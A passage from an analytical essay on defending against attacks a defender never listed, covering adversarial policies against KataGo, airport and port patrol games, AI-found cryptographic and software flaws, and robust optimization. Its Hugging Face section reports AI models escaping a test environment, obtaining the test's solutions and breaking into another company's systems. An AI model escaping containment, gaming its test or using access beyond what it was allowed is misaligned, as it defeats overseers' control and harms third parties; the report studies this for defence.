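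DeepStack nevertheless beat 33 professionals by 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 44,852 hands. Local best response lost at least 350 thousandths per hand to it under every setting tried, including those with 56 bet sizes. Like the earlier program's success against listed bets, this doesn't rule out flaws that a more thorough attacker would find.

DeepStack's list of future bets is as short as the lists that had failed, but DeepStack recalculates from the actual situation at each decision. An unlisted bet therefore affects one decision instead of causing errors through the rest of the hand. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) describes another way to recalculate from early in the game, without following a precomputed strategy or translating unlisted bets into listed ones.

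Re-solving is the most encouraging result here for a defender with an incomplete list, but it depends on knowing the rules. When a poker program meets a bet missing from its plan, it can still use the rules of poker to determine immediately what the opponent did, how many chips are at stake and which replies are legal. The port-and-depot company could respond in the same way to a boat of an unexpected size. It could do so for the sabotaged supplier only if it noticed the sabotage in time and understood how the supplier affected both sites.

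### A weak Go player that beats KataGo

Go programs choose from all the legal moves, so an opponent cannot attack them with an unlisted move, as one can with an unlisted bet in poker. They lose when they misjudge where the moves lead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such errors in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training another program solely to beat it.

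KataGo learned Go by playing itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search examines possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, each of which extends or revisits one line of play. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits per move.

The attacking program trained by playing a frozen copy of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not access its weights. An untrained attacker would lose every game to KataGo and learn slowly, so Wang and colleagues started it against early, weak versions and moved it on to stronger ones as it improved.

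The attacking program first succeeded by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules for computer Go gave the attacker more points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training that used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's own. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

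They repeated the training against the repaired program, and a quite different attack emerged. The new attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, surrounds the ring and captures all of it. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects this only one move before the capture. The attack also works on KataGo without the repair:

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
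|---|---|
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

The last two figures come from 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so a defender could not solve the problem just by searching longer. The attacker used only 600 visits, and giving it more didn't help.

The program trained to attack KataGo beats it, and KataGo beats professional Go players, yet the attacker loses to amateurs. A ranking by general skill would put the attacker last, so a defender cannot use such a ranking to work out who can exploit whom. This is bad news for a defender facing a more capable AI, because the attacker doesn't have to be better at everything. It only has to find one type of position that the defender misjudges. Training the attacker to do this took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

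People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned it from the attacker's game records and played it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, according to the project's page *Human games*. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo received two stones in his 2026 match.

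KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023 the attacker that had prompted this change won none of 50 games against a new network, even when the network used only 32 visits. But after the attacker trained further against repaired networks, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

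Tseng and colleagues then tested three repairs more thoroughly. They attacked later versions of KataGo, to which Wu had added more hand-chosen positions. They ran nine rounds in which a defender learned to beat the latest attacker and an attacker then learned to beat the new defender. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

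| Defender | Newly trained attacker | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring attack from the last round | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring attack trained separately | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
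| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute that led the work. The May 2024 network had already trained on positions from both attacks on the December version, but a new ring attack still beat it in more than half of their games. The attackers trained differently, so the higher win rate doesn't show that the extra training made KataGo weaker.

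Wu had suggested that KataGo's type of network might judge groups of stones too locally to cope with large rings. The transformer result counts against this explanation, because the transformer has a different structure and still lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original attacker, which had not yet trained against it. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the more likely cause. A program that trains only against itself may never meet the positions that would expose a mistake both sides make.

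In the gift attack, which does not involve rings, the attacker gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then prevents KataGo from recapturing. Wu found that the network's estimates in these positions stayed the same when he changed the repetition rule. The rule rarely affects a game, and the network had apparently never learned that it decides the result in these positions. KataGo received the rule as an input but failed to use it.

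Ring attacks keep returning because there are so many kinds of ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu listed some of the ways they can vary: the size of the ring, the space inside it, whether the group within is alive, how many free points each group has, and whether there is another ring inside. These features combine into an enormous number of situations, few of which arise in self-play. An attacker settles on the first one or two that work, so training against it leaves the network vulnerable to the others. People who know the attack find most of these variants equally easy to defend against because they understand the general idea of a ring, whereas the networks seem to learn particular examples.

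The repairs made attacks harder. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to attackers it had trained against. The separately trained attacker, which had not trained against the intermediate versions, won often when the defender searched with 512 visits but almost never at 4,096. The project's page, *Iterated adversarial training*, reports that another new attacker won 91.5% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Only the attacker from the last round, which had trained for longer, still won often against deep search.

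The computing figures can be read as favoring either the attacker or the defender. The attacker from the last round used 26% as much computing as its defender had in total, including the defender's original training, and the separately trained attacker used less than 5%. However, within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, if someone can produce varied attacks with less computing. Wang and colleagues also thought it plausible that much more training of this kind would make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computing, though no experiment has yet reached that point.

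Some later methods look for weaknesses without training an attacker by reinforcement learning. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches directly for situations that a program handles badly. It needs no training, runs quickly and doesn't depend on how the program works inside. This could help with the shortage of varied attacks, although finding more failures still wouldn't show how many remain.

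Other ways of training the defender may also do better than self-play. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a population of different opponents, or using methods that aim directly at an equilibrium, as DeepNash did in the board game Stratego. They did not test either in Go.

### Fixed rules and free practice

In all these experiments the rules stayed fixed. KataGo's attacker could place a stone or pass, and a poker opponent could choose a different bet but could not look at the program's cards. The experiments therefore don't measure how often an attacker would find actions outside the rules, or how much damage such actions would do.

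The attackers also had unusually good conditions for finding weaknesses. Local best response looked up what a program would do with every possible hand, and KataGo's attacker could play as many games as it needed against a copy of its target, with no penalty for losing. Someone attacking a bank seldom has a copy of its systems to practise on. The bank may also notice failed attempts and change its defences, whereas KataGo's network stayed the same throughout an attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the defender keep learning while the attacker learns, but didn't test this.

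Denying the attacker access to the defender helps, but only partly. The ring attacker, trained on KataGo alone, still won some games against two other programs, 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Once Pelrine understood the idea behind the attack, he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could develop an attack on a public system and then use it on a private one.

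They also caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the win rates in these experiments are a poor guide to other systems. The importance of a given rate depends on how much harm a loss does. A Go program that loses 3.5% of its games against a strange opponent is still excellent, but at the same rate, a defender who could not survive a single loss would have about a 30% chance of losing at least once in ten independent attacks.

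## The record of deployed defences and of attacks found by AI

Airports, harbours and computer networks have no rulebook like those of poker and Go. The evidence about them comes from defences that agencies built using lists of attacks, and from attacks that AI systems found in places experts had already checked.

### Patrols at an airport and in a port

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to decide where to set up vehicle checkpoints, and that November they started using it for dog patrols too. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, models the problem as a Stackelberg game with the police as the defender. In the checkpoint version, the attacker picks one inbound road or does not attack. In the dog version, the attacker has eight options, since he can pick one of seven terminals or not attack. The police have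 up to 784 options, because there are many ways to spread several dog teams over the terminals.

ARMOR allows for several types of attacker, from amateurs to well-financed terrorists, and gives each type its own probability and payoff table. It looks for

max over x of ( sum over types t of p(t) · R(t, x, a(t, x)) ),

where x is the police's mixed strategy, p(t) is the chance of facing type t, a(t, x) is the attack that suits type t best once it has seen x, and R is the police's average payoff. The police wanted four types. An older exact method treats every combination of the four types' attacks as a separate column, which makes 8^4 = 4,096 columns, and it could not get past two types in 20 minutes. ARMOR's solver handles the types separately and needed less than 80 seconds for all four.

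Suppose there are two checkpoints for three roads, A, B and C, and road C leads to little of value. The solver might put the checkpoints on A and B 70% of the time, on A and C 15%, and on B and C 15%. The program then draws one of these pairs at random for each time slot. Officers can overrule the draw, and the program warns them if their changes spoil the probabilities.

The dog version has no column for an attacker who strikes two terminals at once, and the checkpoint version has none for an attacker who flies a drone over the perimeter.

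The US Coast Guard began using a similar program, PROTECT, in the port of Boston in April 2011. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) again defines an attack as the choice of a single target. The defender's options are boat trips that start and end at the base, fit within a time limit, and include a quick or a thorough activity in each area on the way. If an activity has a 50% chance of stopping an attack, and the Coast Guard values a foiled attack at 150 and a successful one at −50, the table entry is the expected value, 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × (−50) = 50. To keep the table small, PROTECT merges trips that differ only in their order and drops any trip if another improves on it. For 90-minute patrols, this reduced the memory needed from 540 megabytes to 20.

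Unlike ARMOR, PROTECT assumes that the attacker makes mistakes. The chance that the attacker picks target i is proportional to

e^(λ·G(i)),

where G(i) is what the attacker can expect to gain there and λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the best target. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the attacker comes closer to never making a mistake. An and colleagues took 0.5 to 4 as the plausible range, after consulting Coast Guard experts on terrorist behaviour, and used 1.5 because it gave the best average result over that range. With λ = 1.5, an attacker choosing between targets worth 0 and 2 picks the better one about 95% of the time.

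In simulations, the resulting schedule did better over the plausible range than one designed for a perfect attacker, and its advantage grew when crews did not follow the schedule exactly. However, PROTECT models the game as zero-sum, so the schedule designed for a perfect attacker is the maximin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed result. PROTECT's schedule has a weaker guarantee but does better against the kind of terrorists its experts expected. Adversarial risk analysis makes the same kind of trade-off, and both are equally risky against an attacker who makes fewer mistakes than expected.

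An and colleagues left coordinated attacks, and attackers who watch the patrols in real time, to future work. They also mention documents from the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's house, which discussed blowing up oil tankers from the inside because their hulls are strong. A patrol boat is less likely to stop an attacker already on board. A single column for each target therefore groups attacks with very different chances of success.

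### How anyone could tell whether the patrols worked

Pita and colleagues first compared ARMOR's schedules with uniformly random ones, using the payoffs in ARMOR's own tables. On one Friday, six dog teams placed at random scored −1.47, while three teams placed by ARMOR scored 1.37. This is good evidence that weighting the terminals by importance matters, but neither score would account for an attack missing from the tables.

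Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues reviewed the other evidence in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (2010). In laboratory experiments, volunteers played attackers choosing where to rob pirates guarding their gold, and ARMOR's schedules beat uniformly random ones under every condition tested. The volunteers also chose from a fixed list, and Taylor and colleagues point out that they are not the same sort of people as real attackers.

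In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at the ARMOR checkpoints, and one of those cars held 16 handguns and several rifles. But nobody knows how many weapons got through. Some of the finds may also be due to extra checkpoints. Before ARMOR, the police ran a single checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating order, and a bigger security budget later paid for several at once. Similarly, crews in Boston had documented no illicit activity before PROTECT and reported some afterwards, but they had also received better guidance on how to patrol. A Coast Guard team that plays the part of terrorists judged the new patrols a stronger deterrent, which is an expert opinion rather than a count of attacks.

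A better test would be to switch the system off on random days, but Taylor and colleagues call that impractical at best and unethical at worst. Security agencies also generally avoid live mock attacks because the guards might hurt somebody. Nobody can count the attacks a patrol deterred.

The absence of successful attacks is weak evidence that a defence works when attacks are rare. Suppose an undefended airport would suffer one attack every 20 years on average. It would still have a 78% chance of going five years without one (e^(−5/20) = 0.78). After five years without a successful attack, someone who initially thought a defence equally likely to be perfect or useless should put the chance that it is perfect at only 56%. Those years are even weaker evidence about unlisted attacks, since an attacker may be saving one for later.

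ARMOR and PROTECT probably improved on the routines they replaced, because people are bad at being random and the old patterns were easy to spot. But the evidence for this improvement is of little use in judging how either system would handle an attack that isn't in its tables.

### Twenty-eight biological agents

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security produced another list-based defence, a computer model of the risk that terrorists would release each of 28 biological agents. A National Research Council committee reviewed it more harshly in 2008, finding mathematical errors, needless complexity and a model of disease more detailed than the data could support. The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the model until it was corrected.

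The committee's most basic objection was that experts had supplied the probability of each terrorist decision as a fixed input, as they might for an earthquake. The committee argued that these probabilities should be an output of the analysis, because terrorists watch what the defender does and adjust. Suppose terrorists are equally likely to choose either of two biological agents, each of which would kill 1,000 people. With fixed probabilities, a perfect vaccine against the first agent cuts the expected deaths per attack from 1,000 to 500. If the terrorists notice the vaccine and switch to the second agent, the figure stays at 1,000.

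*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) repeated the criticism. The Department of Homeland Security replied that it valued the review and would adopt every recommendation that was "credible, substantiated and actionable".

As one possible replacement, the committee suggested a three-stage model in which the defender invests, the attacker responds and the defender reacts, similar to the one Brown and colleagues used for infrastructure. Such a model would better predict which of the 28 agents a terrorist would choose, but it would not add new agents to the list. For new or engineered agents, the committee proposed a template for quick estimates, which becomes useful once somebody has recognised the threat.

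### An attack that two years of review had missed

Digital signatures prove who sent a message. HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist even quantum computers, had reached the third round of a US government competition to choose new standards. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), it had survived two years of expert review when the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

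HAWK uses a transformation to hide a very regular lattice, a grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but they had not settled whether finding one was feasible. Mythos Preview found one. The human operator knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on organising the work. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one made the key idea work after another had dismissed it as infeasible.

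The attack effectively halves the strength of a HAWK key. For the smallest version, which the designers had published as a challenge, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore their security but make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the attack became public. The Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026) reports that the withdrawal came about 17 hours later, and that a cryptographer had confirmed the result within about five hours. The designers had more time than that to consider the attack, because Anthropic had told them about it in June.

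Human researchers had come close to finding the same attack. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Daan van Gent, who had worked on attacking HAWK, says his own research was missing only one modest step. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, counts three or four earlier attempts that nearly succeeded, and a human researcher reached similar results later the same week. Ducas thinks the last step is often easier than finding the right direction. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) concludes that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before.

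Key recovery was therefore on every reviewer's list. The reviewers had the right column in the table and the wrong number in it. (What this implies for defences that rest on hard mathematical problems is a matter for conservative bounds.)

Anthropic's other main result concerned AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. At first the model did little work on the problem, and its output said there was nothing easy to find in the most studied cipher in existence. After further prompting, it made the best attack on a weakened version, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, between 200 and 800 times faster. The attack is still impractical because the attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, and it doesn't affect the full cipher. AES has had far more scrutiny than HAWK, and so far that scrutiny seems to have given some assurance of its security.

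### Flaws in software

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had already found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's makers know about it.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that uses it. Epoch AI measured exploit writing with an index that combines about fifteen tests. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview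 fully took over one simulated network in three out of ten attempts, which no other model had done before.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic was offering defenders up to $100 million in credits to search their software with the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching. One startup claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

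The code library curl allows a cleaner comparison because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. But curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so most software probably has more flaws left to find.

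Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers but said the model had not found any entirely new classes of vulnerability. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks noticed that it could chain several minor flaws into a serious exploit. This is a problem for defenders who repair flaws in order of severity, because scoring each flaw separately doesn't show what they can do together. A system with 100 known minor flaws has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, more than a busy security team will check.

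### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals have begun to use AI in the same way. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from early experiments with AI to industrial-scale use. Google's summary, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, announced the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The attackers planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have stopped them by discovering the exploit first.

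SecurityWeek's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* attributes the exploit to a prominent cybercrime group and says it bypassed two-factor authentication in a web-based system administration tool. According to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*, the tool had a built-in assumption about what it could trust, a kind of flaw that traditional automated tools may miss. Misplaced trust is an old kind of mistake, however, and a person reading the code could have spotted it.

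In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, without any criminal directing it. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the agent had entered part of the systems behind the platform and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agent had tampered with the public models and datasets, and said that it had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI.

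Hugging Face did not know at first whose model it was. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their closed test environment (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The test measured hacking ability, and the agent had obtained the solutions. According to Tech Wire Asia (2026), the agent combined weaknesses in several organisations' systems, and Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of its actions, an average of about six a minute over a weekend.

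SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the techniques were familiar and only the speed and autonomy were new. It says that capable people could have found and used the same weaknesses more slowly, and that the usual precautions still apply. This seems right about the techniques, but a list of likely attackers would hardly have included another company's model looking for the answers to its own test. A defender who estimated risks from the motives of criminals and spies would have missed this attacker, even after listing every technique. Feinberg's theory of unawareness allows for cases where one player does not know that another exists.

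### Attacks nobody could list and attacks nobody had time to list

A new attack may be another example of a familiar class, a new combination of familiar steps, or the first example of a new class that relies on something the defenders had not considered.

| Case | What people already knew | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | The right symmetry would allow an attack | A combination of known steps |
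| Weakened AES | The general method of attack | An example of a known class, with one new technique |
| Single software flaws found by Mythos Preview | The types of flaw | Examples of known classes |
| Chains of minor flaws | Attackers can combine flaws | Combinations of known steps |
| Google's two-factor case | Programs sometimes trust what they shouldn't | An example of a known class |
| Hugging Face | The individual moves | A combination of known steps |

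None of the cases here belongs to a new class of attack. A new class would be, for example, a computer sending out data by using its own circuits as a radio, when the defender had thought only of cables and memory sticks. This classification depends on how broadly one defines a class. If "recovering the key" is a class, no attack that recovers a HAWK key can be new, while a narrow enough definition would put every flaw in the table in its own class.

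Under ordinary definitions, the record mostly shows attacks that people could have listed but lacked the time, money or patience to find. This matters to a defender before an attack, though not on the day. If the problem is too little searching, defenders can run the same models on their own systems first, and the small number of flaws found in curl suggests that this works at least sometimes. They would then have to fix what they find, and Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos Preview became widely available, defenders would need to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. Searching known classes of attack, however thoroughly, would not find an attack of the radio kind.

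Six cases are also too few to rule out new classes of attack. If 39% of all attacks found by AI belonged to new classes, a random sample of six would still have about a 5% chance of containing none. These six are far from a random sample, because the record contains only attacks that somebody noticed. Defenders are less likely to notice an attack from a class they have never thought of, and an attacker who finds a new class has good reason to keep it secret.

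Published research is also selective because people prefer to publish results they can check. Mythos Preview took about a week to find its attack on weakened AES, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The attack on HAWK was easier to check because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. An attack that relied on unfamiliar ideas and needed too much computation to run might go unchecked for a long time.

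Much of this evidence also comes from companies describing their own models. Anthropic benefits if people think its models are powerful, and it chose to publish its strongest attacks. It also reports weaker results, such as improvements of less than tenfold against three other well-known algorithms, but it gives no full count of failed attempts. OpenAI had the opposite incentive when it explained how its models had escaped. Outsiders have checked some of the most important claims. HAWK's designers accepted the attack on it, a government institute tested Mythos Preview, and Hugging Face published its account before OpenAI did. Google's belief that criminals used AI to write their exploit is harder for outsiders to check.

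All of these results date from July 2026 or earlier. Anthropic says that language models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier, so the absence of a new class of attack in these results is weak evidence about what later models will find.

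## Robust optimization: planning for the worst case in a chosen set

Engineers often have to settle a design before they know all the numbers that matter to it, such as the loads a bridge will carry. Robust optimization is a way of planning with such numbers. The planner chooses an *uncertainty set* U, the range of cases in which the plan must hold up, and then picks the plan x that solves

max over x of ( min over u in U of payoff(x, u) ).

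A maximin strategy solves the same kind of problem, with the attacker's options in place of the cases in U. But U can also be a continuous range of quantities, such as the amount of damage an attack could do. A defender may be able to estimate that range without being able to describe the attack, so robust optimization seems like a natural way to deal with an incomplete list.

### Large failures from small errors

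Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) laid the foundations of the method in *Robust Convex Optimization* and showed why engineers need it. One of their examples is a cantilever arm, a framework of thin bars that supports a load at its tip. They first divided a fixed amount of material among the bars to make the arm as stiff as possible under that load alone. They measured stiffness by compliance, which is lower for a stiffer arm. A different force, a tenth as strong as the planned load, raised the compliance to more than 3,000 times its original value.

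They then redesigned the arm with a set U that contained the planned load and every combination of forces on the ten free joints up to a tenth of that load's size.

| Design | Compliance under the planned load | Worst compliance under any small load |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the planned load | 1 | over 3,360 |
| Robust | 1.0024 | 1.003 |

The robust arm gives up about a quarter of a percent of its stiffness under the planned load and no longer has the weakness.

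In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) found the same fragility in a standard test problem with 1,000 variables. One of its constraints contains coefficients such as −15.79081, which nobody could have measured so precisely. If the true coefficients differ from the stated ones by up to 0.1%, the optimal plan can miss its target by 450%. Even when the errors are random, the plan fails about half the time. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied 90 such problems and found that, with errors of up to 0.1%, the robust plan's objective value was less than 1% worse than the original plan's in every problem.

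A robust plan can give up this little performance because many problems have a large group of plans that are nearly as good as the best one. Ordinary optimization tends to pick a plan at the edge of the group, where a slight change in the data ruins it, while robust optimization picks one further inside.

The method also partly avoids the growth in combinations that makes lists of attacks so long. If 20 quantities can each be high or low, a planner who lists every combination has 2^20, or about a million, cases to check. If U is a simple shape such as an ellipsoid, and the problem is a linear program, a computer can find the best robust plan without checking each case. But Ben-Tal and Nemirovski proved that some robust problems are NP-hard even when the ordinary version is easy. The method also requires a formula for how the payoff depends on u. Engineers have such a formula for a steel arm,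 but a company seldom has one for its computer network.

### A budget for how much can go wrong

The earliest version of the method, which A. L. Soyster published in 1973, let every uncertain quantity take its worst value at once. Plans that survive this are often very expensive. In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a budget, written Γ, that lets at most Γ quantities take their worst values together. With Γ = 0 the planner trusts all the estimates, and with Γ equal to the number of quantities the method is the same as Soyster's. For a fixed plan whose total cost is uncertain, the planner can easily find the worst case by adding the Γ largest possible overruns to the sum of the expected costs.

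Bertsimas and Sim also showed how to choose Γ when the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way. The chance that a plan breaks a given limit is then at most e^(−Γ²/(2n)), where n is the number of uncertain quantities. With 100 quantities, setting Γ to 31 keeps this chance below 1%, because that many independent errors rarely turn out badly together. An intelligent attacker's choices are not independent, so a defender cannot use this formula to choose Γ.

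How much depends on Γ is clear from a small example. A company keeps assets worth 30 million dollars at three sites, with 10 million at each. Listed attacks cost it at most 2 million per site. An unlisted attack would destroy everything at each site it reached, which is 8 million more. If the company allows for listed attacks everywhere and an unlisted attack at Γ of the sites, its worst-case loss in millions is

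3 × 2 + 8Γ = 6 + 8Γ.

The company could instead spread the same assets over six sites, with 5 million at each. A listed attack would then cost 1 million per site and an unlisted attack 5 million, so the worst-case loss would be 6 + 4Γ million.

| Sites the unlisted attack reaches (Γ) | Loss with three sites | Loss with six sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 14 | 10 |
| 2 | 22 | 14 |
| 3 | 30 | 18 |
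| 6 | not possible | 30 |

If the attack can reach only one site, spreading the assets saves 4 million. But if every site has the same kind of lock and the unlisted attack is a way to open it, the attack reaches every site, and the company loses 30 million whether it has three sites or six. More generally, an attack that reaches a share f of the sites costs 6 + 24f million under both plans. Spreading the assets helps only if doubling the number of sites less than doubles the number the attacker can reach.

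The arithmetic is right in every row, but the recommendation depends entirely on the choice of Γ. The company cannot get Γ from its list of attacks, because Γ describes an attack that is not on the list. It can get some evidence about Γ by looking at what the sites have in common, such as locks, software, suppliers and staff with keys to all of them, but this only helps with shared weaknesses that somebody thinks to check. Computer scientists do something similar when they count how many unknown flaws an intruder would need to cross a network.

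### Ranges of probabilities

A planner who finds planning for the worst case too pessimistic, but doesn't trust any single set of probabilities, can use *distributionally robust optimization*. The planner chooses a family of probability distributions, finds each plan's lowest average payoff across the family, and picks the plan for which it is highest. Suppose that moving to six sites costs the company 3 million, and that an unlisted attack will certainly come. Let c be the chance that it works everywhere, and suppose that otherwise it reaches one site. The average loss in millions is 14(1 − c) + 30c with three sites and 13(1 − c) + 33c with six, including the cost of moving, so moving is worthwhile if c is below 25%. A company that puts c between 5% and 20% plans for 20% and moves, while one that puts it between 5% and 40% plans for 40% and stays. The company doesn't need an exact value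 for c, but it still needs an upper limit, and past break-ins provide little evidence about an attack that nobody has seen.

Ben-Tal and colleagues point out that ordinary robust optimization is the extreme case in which the family includes every distribution over U. They also doubt that probabilities mean much to someone who faces a risk only once. A call centre that handles thousands of calls can promise that only 1% of callers will wait too long, but a saver has only one pension. The same doubt applies to a company that an unlisted attack could bankrupt.

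### Games in which the payoffs are uncertain

Michele Aghassi and Bertsimas brought robust optimization into game theory in 2006. Standard game theory assumes that players either know the payoff table exactly or share a probability distribution over possible tables. Aghassi and Bertsimas assumed only that the table lies in a known uncertainty set, as *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (2015) explains. Each player picks the strategy with the best worst-case payoff over that set, given what the others do. Aghassi and Bertsimas proved that such a game has an equilibrium if each player has finitely many options and the set is bounded. *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* extends the idea to players who plan for a family of distributions.

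In the port-and-depot game, suppose that a strike on the unguarded port might cost anything from 5 to 9 million rather than exactly 6, while the depot still costs 3. The company should plan for 9. Setting 9(1 − p) = 3p gives p = 3/4, so the guard stands at the port three days in four and the average loss is at most 2.25 million. With the old schedule of two days in three, the average loss could reach 3 million. If the port turns out to cost 6, the company loses up to 0.25 million more on average than it would have with the old schedule.

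That seems a reasonable trade for protection against a large error in one of the entries. However, the table still has only two columns, and neither covers the sabotaged supplier.

### Attackers who make mistakes

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, used the method to prepare for a different surprise, an attacker who doesn't choose the target the model expects. DOBSS, the solver behind the airport program ARMOR, assumes that the attacker works out the best target exactly and, if two are equally good, picks the one that is better for the defender. A person who chooses slightly differently can do the defender much more damage than DOBSS predicts.

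Their replacement, COBRA, makes two allowances. The attacker may choose any target whose value is within ε of the best, and COBRA plans for whichever of those hurts the defender most. The attacker may also have a poor idea of the defender's probabilities. People who have seen little tend to assume that all possibilities are equally likely, and they move away from that assumption slowly. COBRA therefore supposes that where the defender uses probability x for one of N options, the attacker believes it to be

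α/N + (1 − α)x.

If the defender chooses between two postings with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and α is 0.5, the attacker believes the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35.

Pita and colleagues tested COBRA on 218 people, who played 2,960 games. Three pirates guarded eight doors, and the player tried to steal treasure from behind an unguarded one. The games used four payoff tables, and players could see what every outcome was worth to both sides. Before choosing a door, a player either had no information about where the pirates tended to stand guard, watched them for 5 or 20 rounds, or learned the exact chance of a pirate at each door. In the main experiment, players started with $8, gained or lost 15 cents per point, and took home an average of $13.09.

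Pita and colleagues set ε at 2.5, which made three or four of the eight doors near-best choices. The table below compares the methods for the first set of payoffs, with players who knew the exact probabilities. The last column gives the share of players whose choice left the pirates at least as well off as the method predicted.

| Method | Payoff it predicted for the pirates | Players who did no worse harm |
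|---|---|---|
| DOBSS | 0.39 | 12.5% |
| COBRA with α = 0 | −0.36 | 70% |
| COBRA with α = 0.37 | −0.30 | 95% |
| Maximin | −1.63 | 100% |

DOBSS made the most optimistic prediction, but seven in eight players did not act as it predicted. The pirates averaged −2.19 points with DOBSS, worse than with the maximin strategy, and −0.33 with the better version of COBRA. DOBSS left one door so exposed that the pirates lost an average of 5 points when a player attacked it.

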